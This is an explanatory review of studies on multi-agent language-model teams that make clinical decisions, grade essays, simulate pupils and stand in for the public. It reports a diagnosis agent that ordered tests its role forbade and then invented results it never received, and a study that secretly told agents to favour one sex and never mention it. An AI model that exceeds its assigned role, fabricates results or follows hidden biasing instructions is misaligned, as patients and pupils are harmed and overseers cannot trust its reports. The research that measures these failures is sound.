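In the MedAgents cases, the auditor found authority bias somewhere in 49.4% and in the first summary in 42.4%, so it can have first appeared after that summary in only about 7%. Some chairs may well become more deferential with each round, but researchers would have to compare the first and later summaries of the same cases to show it. For a hospital, it is more useful to know that most of the authority bias was already present in the first summary.

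### Do the other agents remove invented claims?

In principle, a second and third agent should catch what the first one made up. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested this by checking the explanations that teams wrote as well as their answers. They compared a single agent with three team designs:

- a panel of three specialists, whose chair kept only conclusions that at least two of them supported
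- a debate between three agents, followed by a chair's summary
- a layered team, in which three agents proposed answers, three more rewrote them and a chair produced the final version

The study used four models, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the very small Llama 3.2 3B, on three tasks with 200 cases each. A judge model split every explanation into claims and checked them against the case notes or medical references.

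The teams scored higher than the single agent on the task itself in 23 of 36 comparisons, but they did not usually make fewer false or unsupported claims. The rate of such claims clearly fell in four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, spread over the other three models. In the remaining 24, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. On exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 15.3% alone and 13.1% as a panel, while Llama's rose from 29.7% alone to 32.6% with a panel of three agents and 33.6% with seven.

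With 36 comparisons, one or two would pass this test by chance, but it is unlikely that all four decreases would occur in the same model by chance. The absolute rates are less certain because Jang and colleagues counted a claim as fabricated if their references could neither confirm nor refute it, and some of these claims may be true.

A follow-up experiment suggests that a capable chair can discard many errors that a weaker one would keep. The researchers gave the same saved drafts from layered Qwen teams to a GPT chair instead of a Qwen one. On exam questions, the share of claims that contradicted the references fell from 9.3% to 4.3%, and the share that were unsupported fell from 16.7% to 11.2%.

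### What a chair's persona does to the decision

If the chair's model matters this much, its instructions may matter too. Agents can repeat a meeting about the same patient under four different leaders, which makes it easy to isolate the leader's effect. This is hard to do in hospitals, where nobody can rerun the same meeting. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department and changed only the personas of its chair and deputy.

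The department had seven agents. A resident presented the patient's history, and a radiologist presented the imaging findings, which were supplied as text. A neurologist, an anaesthetist and a rehabilitation physician then assessed the risks. The researchers generated these five statements once for each patient and reused them word for word in every run. After the five statements, the deputy set out options and objections, the rehabilitation physician replied, and the chair chose between operating now, ordering more tests first, treating without surgery and postponing the decision. If the chair was still undecided, it could hold one more round.

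The 20 patients came from published case reports of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which wear in the neck squeezes the spinal cord. The researchers removed the decision and everything after it from each report. The chair and most of the other agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro in October 2026.

The chair had either no persona or one of three. The consultative chair had to ask junior colleagues for their opinions and revise its plan when they raised a good objection. The autocratic chair had to rule quickly and dismiss objections. The avoidant chair had to stress the risks, look for more evidence and shift the decision onto the family where it could. The deputy's instructions changed to match the chair's, so the results reflect the combined effect of chair and deputy. Each version of the department discussed each patient three times.

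| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| More tests first | 42% | 48% | 7% | 95% |
| Treat without surgery | 2% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Surgery now or planned for later | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

With identical evidence, the share of runs that ended in an immediate operation ranged from 2% to 93%. Most of the difference was in timing, because nearly every ruling still led towards surgery. Timing matters less than whether to operate at all, but it is still important for a patient whose spinal cord is under pressure. The avoidant chair ordered an average of 5.1 tests per run, the autocratic chair 0.7 and the chair without a persona 2.8. The avoidant chair also judged surgery justified in only 53% of its rulings, down from 93%.

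A chair's personality can change its decisions even when its persona says nothing about treatment. The original personas also gave instructions, and a chair told to rule quickly will order fewer tests. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second set that described only character and never mentioned treatment, tests or families. The autocratic chair's self-esteem now depended on being right, and the avoidant chair was anxious and afraid of blame. The autocratic chair chose to operate at once in 77.5% of runs, keeping 57% of the original effect, and the avoidant chair did so in 15%, keeping 76%. A developer who describes a chair as "confident and decisive" to make its reports read well could therefore be changing how readily it recommends surgery.

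Personality alone did not reproduce every effect of the explicit rules. Under explicit rules, the autocratic chair left 72% of the neurologist's warnings unaddressed, compared with 50% for the chair without a persona, and only 40% of its plans included a fallback in case something unexpected turned up. With personality alone, it left no more warnings unaddressed than the chair without a persona, and all of its plans included a fallback. Safety training may explain the difference, though the experiment didn't test this.

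The main result held when the researchers ran the chair and deputy on GPT-5.6-Terra. For ten of the patients, the chair chose to operate at once in 50% of runs without a persona, 80% with an autocratic persona and 0% with an avoidant one. They ran each combination only once, so these figures are rough. The experiment also can't establish which chair was best, because the published treatment was one surgical team's choice and another team might reasonably have chosen differently.

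### When agreement between runs means little

Developers sometimes run a system several times and treat matching answers as a sign of reliability. The two most extreme chairs were the most reliable by this standard. All three runs agreed for 50% of patients when the chair had no persona, 85% when it was autocratic and 90% when it was avoidant.

But a chair that nearly always gives the same answer will nearly always agree with itself. Suppose a chair chooses surgery now 93% of the time and more tests 7% of the time, and that it picks at random without looking at the patient. The probability that three runs agree is

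0.93³ + 0.07³ = 0.80.

The autocratic chair agreed with itself for 85% of patients, only about four points more than the 81% expected by chance, calculated from its unrounded shares. The chair without a persona agreed with itself for 50% of patients, but chance would produce 25%, so much more of its agreement depended on the patient.

Fleiss' kappa, a statistic named after Joseph Fleiss, makes this correction for pairs of runs:

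κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of pairs that agree and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The autocratic chair's runs agreed 90% of the time and would have agreed 87.6% of the time by chance, so κ is (0.900 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876), or about 0.20. The chair without a persona had 65% observed agreement and 49.5% chance agreement, so its κ is 0.31. The avoidant chair also scored 0.31 and the consultative chair 0.20.

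With 20 patients, these kappas are too imprecise to rank the chairs. Kappa also becomes unstable when one answer dominates, because its numerator and denominator are then both small. The figures do rule out the conclusion that the autocratic and avoidant chairs had become much more reliable. Both chairs still responded somewhat to the evidence. The autocratic chair hesitated over only three patients, and the neutral chair never chose immediate surgery for any of them, so the autocratic persona seems mainly to have lowered the threshold for surgery.

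One case shows that a consistent chair can miss an important condition. A 75-year-old man had two years of worsening balance, incontinence and mild cognitive decline. A brain scan suggested hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid, and neck scans showed pressure on the spinal cord. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The man's real surgeons had also performed that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse over the following year, and they then put in a shunt to drain the fluid. A test that checked only for consistency and agreement with the surgeons' first choice would have given the autocratic chair a perfect score.

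### Why the best parts made a poor team

Some teams divide a diagnosis into stages instead of debating it. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the records of 2,400 emergency patients who had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or inflamed pouches in the bowel. One agent ordered examinations and tests, a second labelled the laboratory results as high, normal or low, and a third made the diagnosis. The study tried several models at each stage and combined the best ones into a team.

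On half of the records, GPT-4o did best at ordering tests, GPT-4.1 at reading results and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis. A team combining the three in those roles correctly diagnosed 67.7% of 1,190 other patients. The best of the other teams, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash in the first two roles and GPT-4o for diagnosis, scored 77.4%, and the best single agent scored 75.6%. The best team's score is slightly inflated because that team was chosen after the results were known, but the combined team still did poorly, beating only 2 of the 25 others.

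The failure happened at the handover between agents. GPT-4o sometimes stopped before it had ordered an essential test, such as a scan for a patient with pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order the missing tests itself, which its role didn't allow. When no results came back, it made them up. This happened for 165 patients, or 13.9%, compared with 5 for the best team. Among the 174 patients whom only the best team diagnosed correctly, the team of winners had invented results for 81 and gathered too little information for another 63.

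Bedi and colleagues call this an "optimization paradox", but it arose partly because the scores they used to choose the models, though accurate, measured different jobs from the ones the models did in the team. They chose GPT-4o to order tests because it covered the recommended types of test with few tests, a measure that had practically no correlation with correct diagnoses across their systems. They measured Gemini's skill at diagnosis when it was working alone and could decide how many tests to order. In the team, it had to work with whatever GPT-4o sent.

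The models are now old, and a newer one might report that a scan is missing instead of inventing one. The reason for testing the whole team still holds, because a hospital that buys a separate product for each stage faces the same problem. Dividing the work didn't generally improve diagnosis here either, with teams beating single agents in only 53% of pairwise comparisons.

Teams with three different models also tended to score lower (median 71%) than teams with one or two (74% to 75%). Only six teams used three models, so the difference could be due to chance. But it suggests that mixing models to vary their mistakes may lower scores when each agent depends on the previous one's output.

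### Biased doctors and biased patients

Doctors' and patients' attitudes can also affect what information comes out in a consultation. To study this, researchers added a bias to the instructions of either the doctor agent or the patient agent in *AgentClinic*, the simulated clinic mentioned earlier. Some biases were cognitive, such as fixating on a recently seen illness, and others were social, such as a patient distrusting a doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation.

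The tests used two old models as the doctor, GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly without an added bias and between 48% and 51% with one, depending on the type of bias. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor had a cognitive bias, and to about 33% on average with social biases. In some transcripts, a Mixtral doctor with a racial bias was reluctant to order tests that the patient needed.

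GPT-4's result isn't good evidence that it is unbiased. With 215 cases, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the drops in its scores could easily be due to chance. It also refused to act on the instruction in 25 of the 215 dialogues about gender bias. The test therefore partly measured whether a model is willing to play a prejudiced doctor, which differs from whether it treats patients equally when nobody mentions prejudice.

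The patient agents also rated their doctors from 1 to 10. Those told to believe in their own diagnosis rated their confidence 4.7 points lower, although diagnostic accuracy changed little. Social biases lowered patient agents' confidence and their willingness to follow treatment or come back. These ratings are weak evidence about real patients, since an agent instructed to distrust its doctor will report distrust. It matters more that a distrustful patient may share less, because a doctor agent can only reason about what it is told.

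### The bias a team starts with

A clinical team also inherits any bias its model shows without being instructed to. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026), Jia, Wen and colleagues tested ten models in mid-2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and six sizes of Qwen3. They asked each model to assign words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to one of two groups of patients. A score of 0 means no association, and a score of 1 means a complete stereotype. A model that gave 80% of the favourable words to one group and 80% of the unfavourable words to the other would score 0.6.

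The average was 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status, the two strongest of the six categories. Models with stronger associations were also more likely to make stereotyped choices in short medical scenarios, and step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias. Some scenarios were artificial, however. A model might have to invent a white patient and a Black patient and then say which one followed medical advice. It had no facts about the patients and could not decline, so it had little except the stereotype to base its answer on.

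*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as the medical facts would suggest. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns.

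Bias can therefore mean too much treatment as well as too little. Neither study tested teams, so they don't show whether discussion would widen the gaps. In the simulated negotiation over intensive-care beds, the outcome depended heavily on which principles the other agent followed.

### What doctors found in the summaries

Hospitals have so far used these systems mainly to prepare summaries, and doctors report less dramatic problems with this use. In the Mayo Clinic's *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*, the system worked from up to 1,000 of a patient's most recent notes. Five physicians rated its summaries from 0 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, clarity, safety, usefulness and other qualities. The average ratings were all above 2.8, and in 96% of survey responses the physicians said the system would save time.

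The physicians complained that the summaries were too long and lacked some of the details that particular specialties need. They also complained that some links to sources failed and some references did not lead clearly to the original document. The physicians could ask the system for missing details in a chat window, but that only works if the reader notices that something is missing.

An automated comparison with existing summaries is consistent with these complaints. It measured recall, the share of facts in the existing summary that the new one also contained, and precision, the share of the new summary's claims that the existing one supported. Recall was higher than precision, so the system captured much of the expected content and added a good deal more. The extra claims may have been correct, because a true fact that the original author left out lowers precision just as an invented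 one does. Someone has to check the notes to tell the two apart.

Ellis-Caleo and colleagues also used checklists of facts to score the tumour-board summaries at Stanford, but a separate Stanford project shows more clearly what doctors have to correct. Stanford University (2026) describes a pilot in the summer of 2025 in which a single agent, rather than a team, drafted hospital discharge summaries for the doctors who would see the patient next. According to TechTarget, reviewing physicians found inaccuracies in 20% of the summaries and invented content in 2%. Omissions were frequent, but the physicians rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm.

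Most of the omissions were plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis or alternatives to it, and details that the summary mentioned but should have stressed. According to the study, doctors could spot these gaps on review, and none of them changed immediate treatment. Missing doubts about the diagnosis are the most worrying for a tumour board. If a summary presents an uncertain diagnosis as settled, the specialists may go straight to discussing treatment, and they are less likely to notice the omission than a doctor who has just looked after the patient.

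## What goes wrong when agent teams grade or simulate students?

Essay-scoring teams often come closer to human marks than a single agent with a simple prompt. Most of that gain comes from showing the agents essays that people have already marked and from scoring each quality of the writing separately. Discussion between agents adds less, and it can lower marks when one agent has a strict persona. When teams simulate pupils, the problem is that capable models are poor at imitating a struggling child.

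### Where the gains in essay scoring come from

Researchers usually measure agreement with human markers using quadratic weighted kappa. Like Fleiss' kappa, it corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, but it penalizes a two-point difference between marks four times as heavily as a one-point difference.

*LLM Agents at the Roundtable* (Jang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Roundtable Essay Scoring. Four agents with personas such as a middle-school teacher each write their own marking criteria and score the essay on three of them, with reasons. The four personas then discuss the essay, and a moderator sets the final mark. On essays by pupils in grades 7 to 10, kappa with GPT-4.1 mini rose from 0.364 for a single agent to 0.483 for the team, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku it rose from 0.370 to 0.499. On one of the eight essay topics, though, the team's kappa was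 only 0.23 with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.16 with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One model writes all four parts of this system's discussion in a single response, so it isn't really an exchange between agents. The discussion also accounts for the smaller part of the gain. Without it, GPT-4.1 mini was already 21% above the single agent, and adding it raised this to 33%. Increasing the number of criteria from four to twelve improved kappa by 23%. A fairer comparison would give one agent the same twelve criteria.

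*MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a debate between agents about each quality of an essay, such as ideas or organisation. An advocate lists the essay's strengths, a skeptic replies with its weaknesses, and a judge gives the mark. The judge also sees similar essays with human marks, ideally one for every possible score. With GPT-5, agreement with human marks for ideas reached a kappa of 0.75 on one set of essays, compared with 0.69 between two human markers. For spelling, grammar and punctuation, kappa was only 0.19, compared with 0.57 between the human markers.

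Keramati and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested each version on cases where at least one human had given the highest or lowest possible mark. These cases matter because models tend to give middling marks to very weak and very strong work. The table shows how often each version came within one point of the extreme mark, across 2,474 cases from one essay set.

| Version | Within one point |
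|---|---|
| Single agent | 47.7% |
| Single agent with marked examples | 56.6% |
| Separate judge for each quality | 42.4% |
| Separate judges and debate | 57.5% |
| Separate judges and marked examples | 75.3% |
| Separate judges, debate and marked examples | 79.5% |

Debate added 15 points when the judges had no examples but only 4 when they did. With separate judges, the examples added at least 22 points whether or not the judges debated. A school that sets a new kind of essay would therefore still need people to mark some essays first to serve as examples. The researchers ran each version only once, so the 4-point difference is less certain than the larger ones.

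They then examined 173 marks that differed from the human average by more than a point, even though the human markers had largely agreed with each other. Of these, 146 were too low. In about a third of the errors, the judge had adopted one side's framing of the essay, and in another sixth it had accepted a false claim from the debate. The skeptic speaks last, which may help explain why most of the marks were too low. Another 46 errors occurred because the dataset replaces names with placeholders such as "@PERSON", which the system treated as bad writing.

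### A strict and a lenient judge do not cancel out

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a strict language-model judge and a lenient one would settle on a fair mark between them. It used 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of English news articles, with GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5. The two judges marked each text from 1 to 5, read each other's marks and reasons, and revised their marks over four more rounds. The final mark was the average of the two judges' last marks.

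The table gives the essay results, averaged over the six models. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the essays by mark matches the human markers' order.

| | Average mark | Typical error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 3.49 | – | – |
| Single neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.504 |
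| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.58 | 0.478 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.499 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.451 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.424 |
| Strict and lenient, marks hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.399 |

When the strict and lenient judges graded together, they gave 2.90, which is below the 3.15 midpoint of their separate averages, so the strict judge had more influence on the discussion. Song and colleagues also say that the lenient prompt has only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, but they measure both effects from the human average, which is higher than a neutral judge's. Compared with the neutral judge, the strict prompt lowered essay marks by 0.61 and the lenient prompt raised them by 0.23. On the summaries, the lenient prompt had a slightly larger effect than the strict one, but the pair's average was still below the midpoint.

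The wording of the prompts may be partly responsible. In later rounds of the essay test, the prompts required the lenient judge to lower any mark it had given without evidence, but merely allowed the strict judge to raise marks that were too harsh. The instructions for the summaries were more even, and the pair ended 0.12 below the halfway point, compared with 0.25 for the essays.

Song and colleagues conclude that the strict role causes most of the harm, rather than the discussion. The size of the errors supports this conclusion. Two neutral judges who discussed the essays had a typical error only 0.09 higher than a single judge's, while the strict and lenient pair's was 0.29 higher. The conclusion is less clear for how the essays were ranked. A strict judge working alone ranked them about as well as a neutral one, because it gave every essay a lower mark. Discussion between two neutral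 judges accounts for about two-thirds of the strict and lenient pair's loss in rank correlation, and nearly all of that loss came from the two smaller Gemma models.

A uniformly harsh agent team does little damage if a school uses the marks only to rank pupils, but if there is a fixed pass mark, losing nearly half a point on a five-point scale will fail some pupils who should have passed.

Closer agreement between judges again did not mean greater accuracy. The two Qwen3.5-27B judges ended 0.002 points apart on average but had the largest error of any model, 1.28. The Gemma 3 4B judges stayed more than half a point apart and had an error of 0.60. The larger Gemma 3 27B did equally well alone and as a strict and lenient pair, so pairing doesn't always do harm. All six models are fairly small, and stronger models' scores may shift less when paired with a strict judge.

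These results fit with the gains in MADRAG, where the advocate and the skeptic argue but a single judge sets the mark, using human-marked essays as examples of each score. In Song and colleagues' design, the judges could rely only on a short description of each score and on each other.

### Biases that grow when judges debate

Graders can also respond to things unrelated to quality. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models decide which of two chatbot answers was better. They then checked whether the verdict stayed the same after a change that should not matter: swapping the order of the answers, padding one of them, adding a claim that most people preferred one, or telling the model to reason through the question first.

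One agent gave a verdict, a critic challenged it, and the first agent could revise its verdict over three rounds. Verdicts became less consistent after one round in all nine pairings of judge and critic. On one of the two benchmarks, consistency fell by an average of 10 percentage points in tests of the instruction to reason first, 9 for the order, 8 for the padding and 4 for the claim about popularity. Later rounds changed little. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models tested, kept its verdict after a change of order 82% of the time when judging alone and 72% after debating another copy of itself.

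Some of this may be instability rather than bias. The measure counts every changed verdict, including changes that happen by chance and changes away from the padded or popular answer. The critic's instructions also encouraged it to disagree, which would make verdicts less stable even without bias. Either way, the grading would be unfair to a pupil whose mark depended on the order in which the system read two essays.

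A chair model that read several independent verdicts before giving its own did better. On all four tests in one benchmark and two of the four in the other, GPT-4o mini was more consistent when it first read verdicts from four models than when it judged alone. Across all versions of this design, consistency was usually within two points of a single judge's. Ma and colleagues tested choices between chatbot answers, so the size of these effects on school essays is unknown.

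### When every mark comes with a good reason

A pupil who appeals against a mark will want to see the reasons for it. *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues, 2026) suggests caution about relying on the reasons an agent team gives. In the study, five Qwen 2.5 72B agents marked 72 essays on a scale of 1 to 6, with twelve at each level. One agent proposed a mark, two supplied evidence and linked it to the marking criteria, a fourth could object, and a fifth acted as judge and decided the mark.

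The first version gave the same mark as the human experts on 20 essays, compared with 12 expected from random guessing. In debates that ended in a correct mark, agents tended to justify their views using the criteria and to agree. In debates that ended in a wrong mark, they more often proposed and challenged marks without referring to the criteria. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompts to make agents cite a criterion, and the number of correct marks rose to 29.

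The new prompts corrected 17 marks but made 8 correct ones wrong. If each of those 25 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a result at least this good would occur about 5% of the time, so the improvement is plausible but uncertain. The effect on the transcripts was much larger. Messages that used the criteria to justify a view rose from 52 to 225, objections fell from 57 to 12, and debates that led to correct marks became practically indistinguishable from those that led to wrong ones. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may simply have made every debate sound well grounded. With the first version, teachers could have used the style of a debate as a rough warning that the mark was wrong. The new prompts removed that warning sign, and 43 of the 72 marks were still wrong.

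### A feedback team and its fairness check

Agent teams look more promising for writing comments than for deciding marks. *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models* (Zhang and Luo, 2026) describes an agent team built for an online course on AI, in which 28 adult learners wrote short reflections after each class. An evaluator agent scores each reflection from 0 to 3 on four criteria. Other agents look for biased or exclusionary wording, add questions to make the learner think, combine everything into one comment, and check the result.

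Three trained graders gave the team's comments on 84 reflections an average score of 3.97 out of 5, with tone rated highest (4.22) and practical usefulness lowest (3.76). Each comment took about half a minute and cost well under a cent, so learners could get feedback that their teachers had no time to write. The study didn't compare the team with a single agent. The one sample comment that Zhang and Luo print is about 160 words long, over the 120-word limit, and gives at least five pieces of advice.

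The evaluator's scores agreed only moderately with human scores, at a kappa of 0.46. They are used unchanged, so the agent that looks for bias can improve the wording of a comment but can't correct an unfair mark.

In Zhang and Luo's fairness check, the average scoring error was 0.90 points for reflections with low human scores and 0.40 for the rest. On the criterion for real-world applications, the averages were 1.50 and 0.40. This difference is concerning because weaker learners depend most on accurate feedback, but the low group had only 12 reflections. Some of these probably had low scores because the human graders were too harsh, which would make the system look inaccurate even where it was right.

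The check can't detect bias against a social group. Suppose a system marks everyone who writes in one dialect half a point too low and everyone else half a point too high. If both groups contain the same mix of weak and strong writers, the average error is half a point in each band and the check shows no gap. Zhang and Luo collected no demographic data that would have revealed such a bias.

None of the studies described here measured whether a grading team treats pupils differently by sex, race, first language or family income, so they provide no evidence on whether discussion between agents reduces or increases such bias.

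### Predicting failure with a planted bias

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared girls and boys in a related task, predicting which pupils will fail. They used the records of 395 pupils in mathematics and 649 in Portuguese, and tested the predictions on a fifth of them. They secretly told some agents to favour one sex in borderline cases and never to mention it. The study measured how far this planted bias spread, so its results don't show how biased the models are without it.

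The study tested three designs. In the first, one agent predicts each pupil's chance of failing. In the second, another agent first summarises the patterns in the data. The third adds a judge agent and a conventional statistical model, which is trained on past records and takes no instructions. If the predicting agent and the statistical model agree on whether a pupil will pass or fail, the system uses the statistical model's estimate. If they disagree, the judge decides.

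To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues define Favor Bias Strength as

FBS = (*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*r*₂ − *b*₂),

where *b* is the predicted failure rate without the secret instruction and *r* is the rate with it. The subscript 1 stands for the favoured group and 2 for the other. Suppose a system normally predicts that 30% of girls and 35% of boys will fail, and that an instruction to favour girls changes this to 22% and 39%. FBS is then (0.30 − 0.22) + (0.39 − 0.35) = 0.12.

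This is the change in the gap between the groups, which grew from 5 percentage points to 17. FBS therefore measures only the effect of the instruction and leaves out any existing unfairness. If the system had been too harsh on girls before the instruction, a positive score could mean that it had become fairer.

Wu and colleagues report that when all the agents have the bias, the total effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects. Their figures support this for only some models. The table shows FBS in mathematics for the third design, with instructions to favour girls.

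| Model | Summary agent only | Predictor only | Judge only | Sum | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

In mathematics, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, and smaller for the other three models. Only Gemini 3's excess is clearly larger than the margin of error. The test covered 79 pupils, about half of them girls, so GPT-5.4's excess amounts to one or two pupils. In Portuguese, the joint effect exceeded the sum for three models, but none of the differences was convincing.

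The way cases are routed can explain Gemini's result. If the predictor is fair, a biased judge has little influence, because the predictor seldom disagrees with the statistical model and so few cases reach the judge. A biased predictor creates more disagreements, but a fair judge can settle them correctly. When both are biased, the predictor sends more borderline pupils to a judge that favours the same group.

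The statistical model was a strong defence against a single biased agent. When only the predictor was secretly instructed to favour girls in mathematics, average FBS fell by 74%, from 0.205 in the second design to 0.054 in the third. When every agent had the instruction, it fell by only about 30%. A statistical model can also learn unfair patterns from past records, and FBS would not detect these because they affect the predictions both with and without the instruction.

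The size of the effect also depended on which gender the instruction favoured. For a single agent in mathematics, favouring girls produced an average FBS of 0.246 and favouring boys 0.095, while in Portuguese favouring boys had the larger effect. A tester who tries only one direction could therefore wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

### Why simulated pupils know too much

Simulated pupils let trainee teachers practise and developers try out lessons without using real children. To be useful, they have to make the mistakes children make. This is hard for language models, a problem that *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls a "competence paradox". Developers train models to know a lot and correct their own mistakes, then ask them to play pupils who do neither. Prompting a model to act like a beginner doesn't remove what it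 knows.

Suppose a pupil believes that a decimal with more digits is always larger. She will wrongly say that 0.125 is larger than 0.3, and correctly say that 0.75 is larger than 0.5. A model playing a weak pupil may get the first question wrong, then compare 0.125 with 0.4 correctly, or explain its mistake in terms of place value, which the pupil doesn't understand. Its score might match hers, but a teacher could not work out what to explain, because no single misunderstanding produced the answers.

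Ming Li and colleagues (2025) told models to imitate students at particular levels of ability, but the models still did well on the tasks. In interviews with Martynova and colleagues (2025), teachers who had tutored simulated students said the students all used complex language and showed little emotional response.

A model can also drift out of its role. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The simulated students talked about their school day for nine turns. Every three turns, the model filled in a questionnaire about its character, and three other models rated the behaviour in the conversation without access to the instructions for the role.

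The simulated students described themselves consistently throughout. In open conversation, however, those with moderate or high symptoms showed them less and less. A developer who only asked the simulated students about themselves would miss this drift. Using fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework reduced the drift by up to 97%.

Those questions repeatedly involve situations in which ADHD symptoms are likely to appear. They show that a model can produce the behaviour when prompted, but a trainee teacher won't follow a script. Some of the fading may also be realistic, since people with ADHD don't show symptoms in every exchange. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured whether the characters were stable and do not claim that they resemble real students.

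Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) try to fix the problem in *AgentSchool* by storing each simulated pupil's knowledge outside the conversation. Each pupil has a map of the subject with a level of mastery for each part, a set of ways of thinking and a list of misconceptions. Teaching can change all of these. The pupil with the decimal problem would keep it until a lesson changed that entry. In tests with five models, these pupils differed more from each other in mastery and misconceptions than pupils in a simpler simulator did.

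This is a better design than asking a model to act confused, but greater variety doesn't make the simulated pupils accurate. The language model that writes their answers can still do decimals correctly, and that ability may show in what they write. Ye and colleagues distinguish believable classroom talk from a faithful model of how learning happens, and only a comparison with real pupils can show that a simulation is faithful.

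### Lessons tuned on pupils who learn too fast

Suppose a developer uses simulated pupils to test two lessons on decimals, a short one with a single explanation and a longer one with repeated practice. The simulated pupils understand after the first explanation, so both lessons get the same results and the developer chooses the short one. Real pupils who were already doing well may cope with it, but those who needed the practice, whom the simulation represented worst, will fall behind.

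The same error could mislead a ministry that uses simulated classes to decide whether to cut small-group teaching. If the weakest simulated pupils recover after a hint, the extra teaching will look like a waste of money. A simulation could make this error even if its average test score matched that of a real class, because it could still be wrong about who struggles and why.

Trainee teachers who practise on simulated pupils may also misjudge their own teaching. Yuan and colleagues warn of a "pedagogical placebo", in which a simulated pupil grasps a difficult idea after a simple hint and the trainee takes this as proof of good teaching. The concern is reasonable, but they did not test it on trainees. Practising how to phrase a question carries less risk than using the simulated pupil's progress to judge whether the teaching worked.

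Simulated pupils could also introduce social bias. Yuan and colleagues point out that a model may draw on stereotypes to portray a struggling child. If the model's weak pupils tend to write in a particular dialect, a tutoring system tuned on them could learn to give easier work to anyone who writes that way, regardless of ability.

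## Can simulated stakeholders stand in for the public?

Simulated stakeholders can help officials find arguments they have overlooked, but they are still a poor guide to what real people think or how discussion would change their minds. When researchers recreated a South Korean public deliberation with six models, the final majority in every version was the opposite of the real panel's. Even an accurate simulation would not give the public a say in the decision.

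### The case for a rehearsal

Governments can't hold real public deliberations often because they take a lot of time and money. Supporters of simulation propose it as a cheap rehearsal. In the University of Birmingham's account of its 2025 workshop, each agent could represent a viewpoint, a stakeholder or a goal, and officials could explore a policy's outcomes before it takes effect. The account also calls for stress-testing these systems in the settings where they would be used. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes "democratic proxy citizens", which could answer questions that real people haven't been asked and fill gaps in participation. For example, if no night workers came to a meeting about bus routes, an agent could at least suggest what they might object to.

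*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduces ADEPT, a system that imitates an ethics committee. Six personas decide how to ration ventilators in a pandemic. They make opening statements, reply to each other and vote in secret, and the system records every line. Zohny ran two panels that differed in two members. The table shows the votes, as listed in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*.

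| Policy | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Best chance of survival first, with withdrawal if a patient worsens | Intensive-care nurse, consequentialist | – |
| Best chance of survival first, with a weighted lottery to break ties | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal adviser |
| One allocation, with no withdrawal unless treatment is futile | – | Virtue ethicist, Kantian |
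| As the first policy, with extra points for essential workers | – | – |

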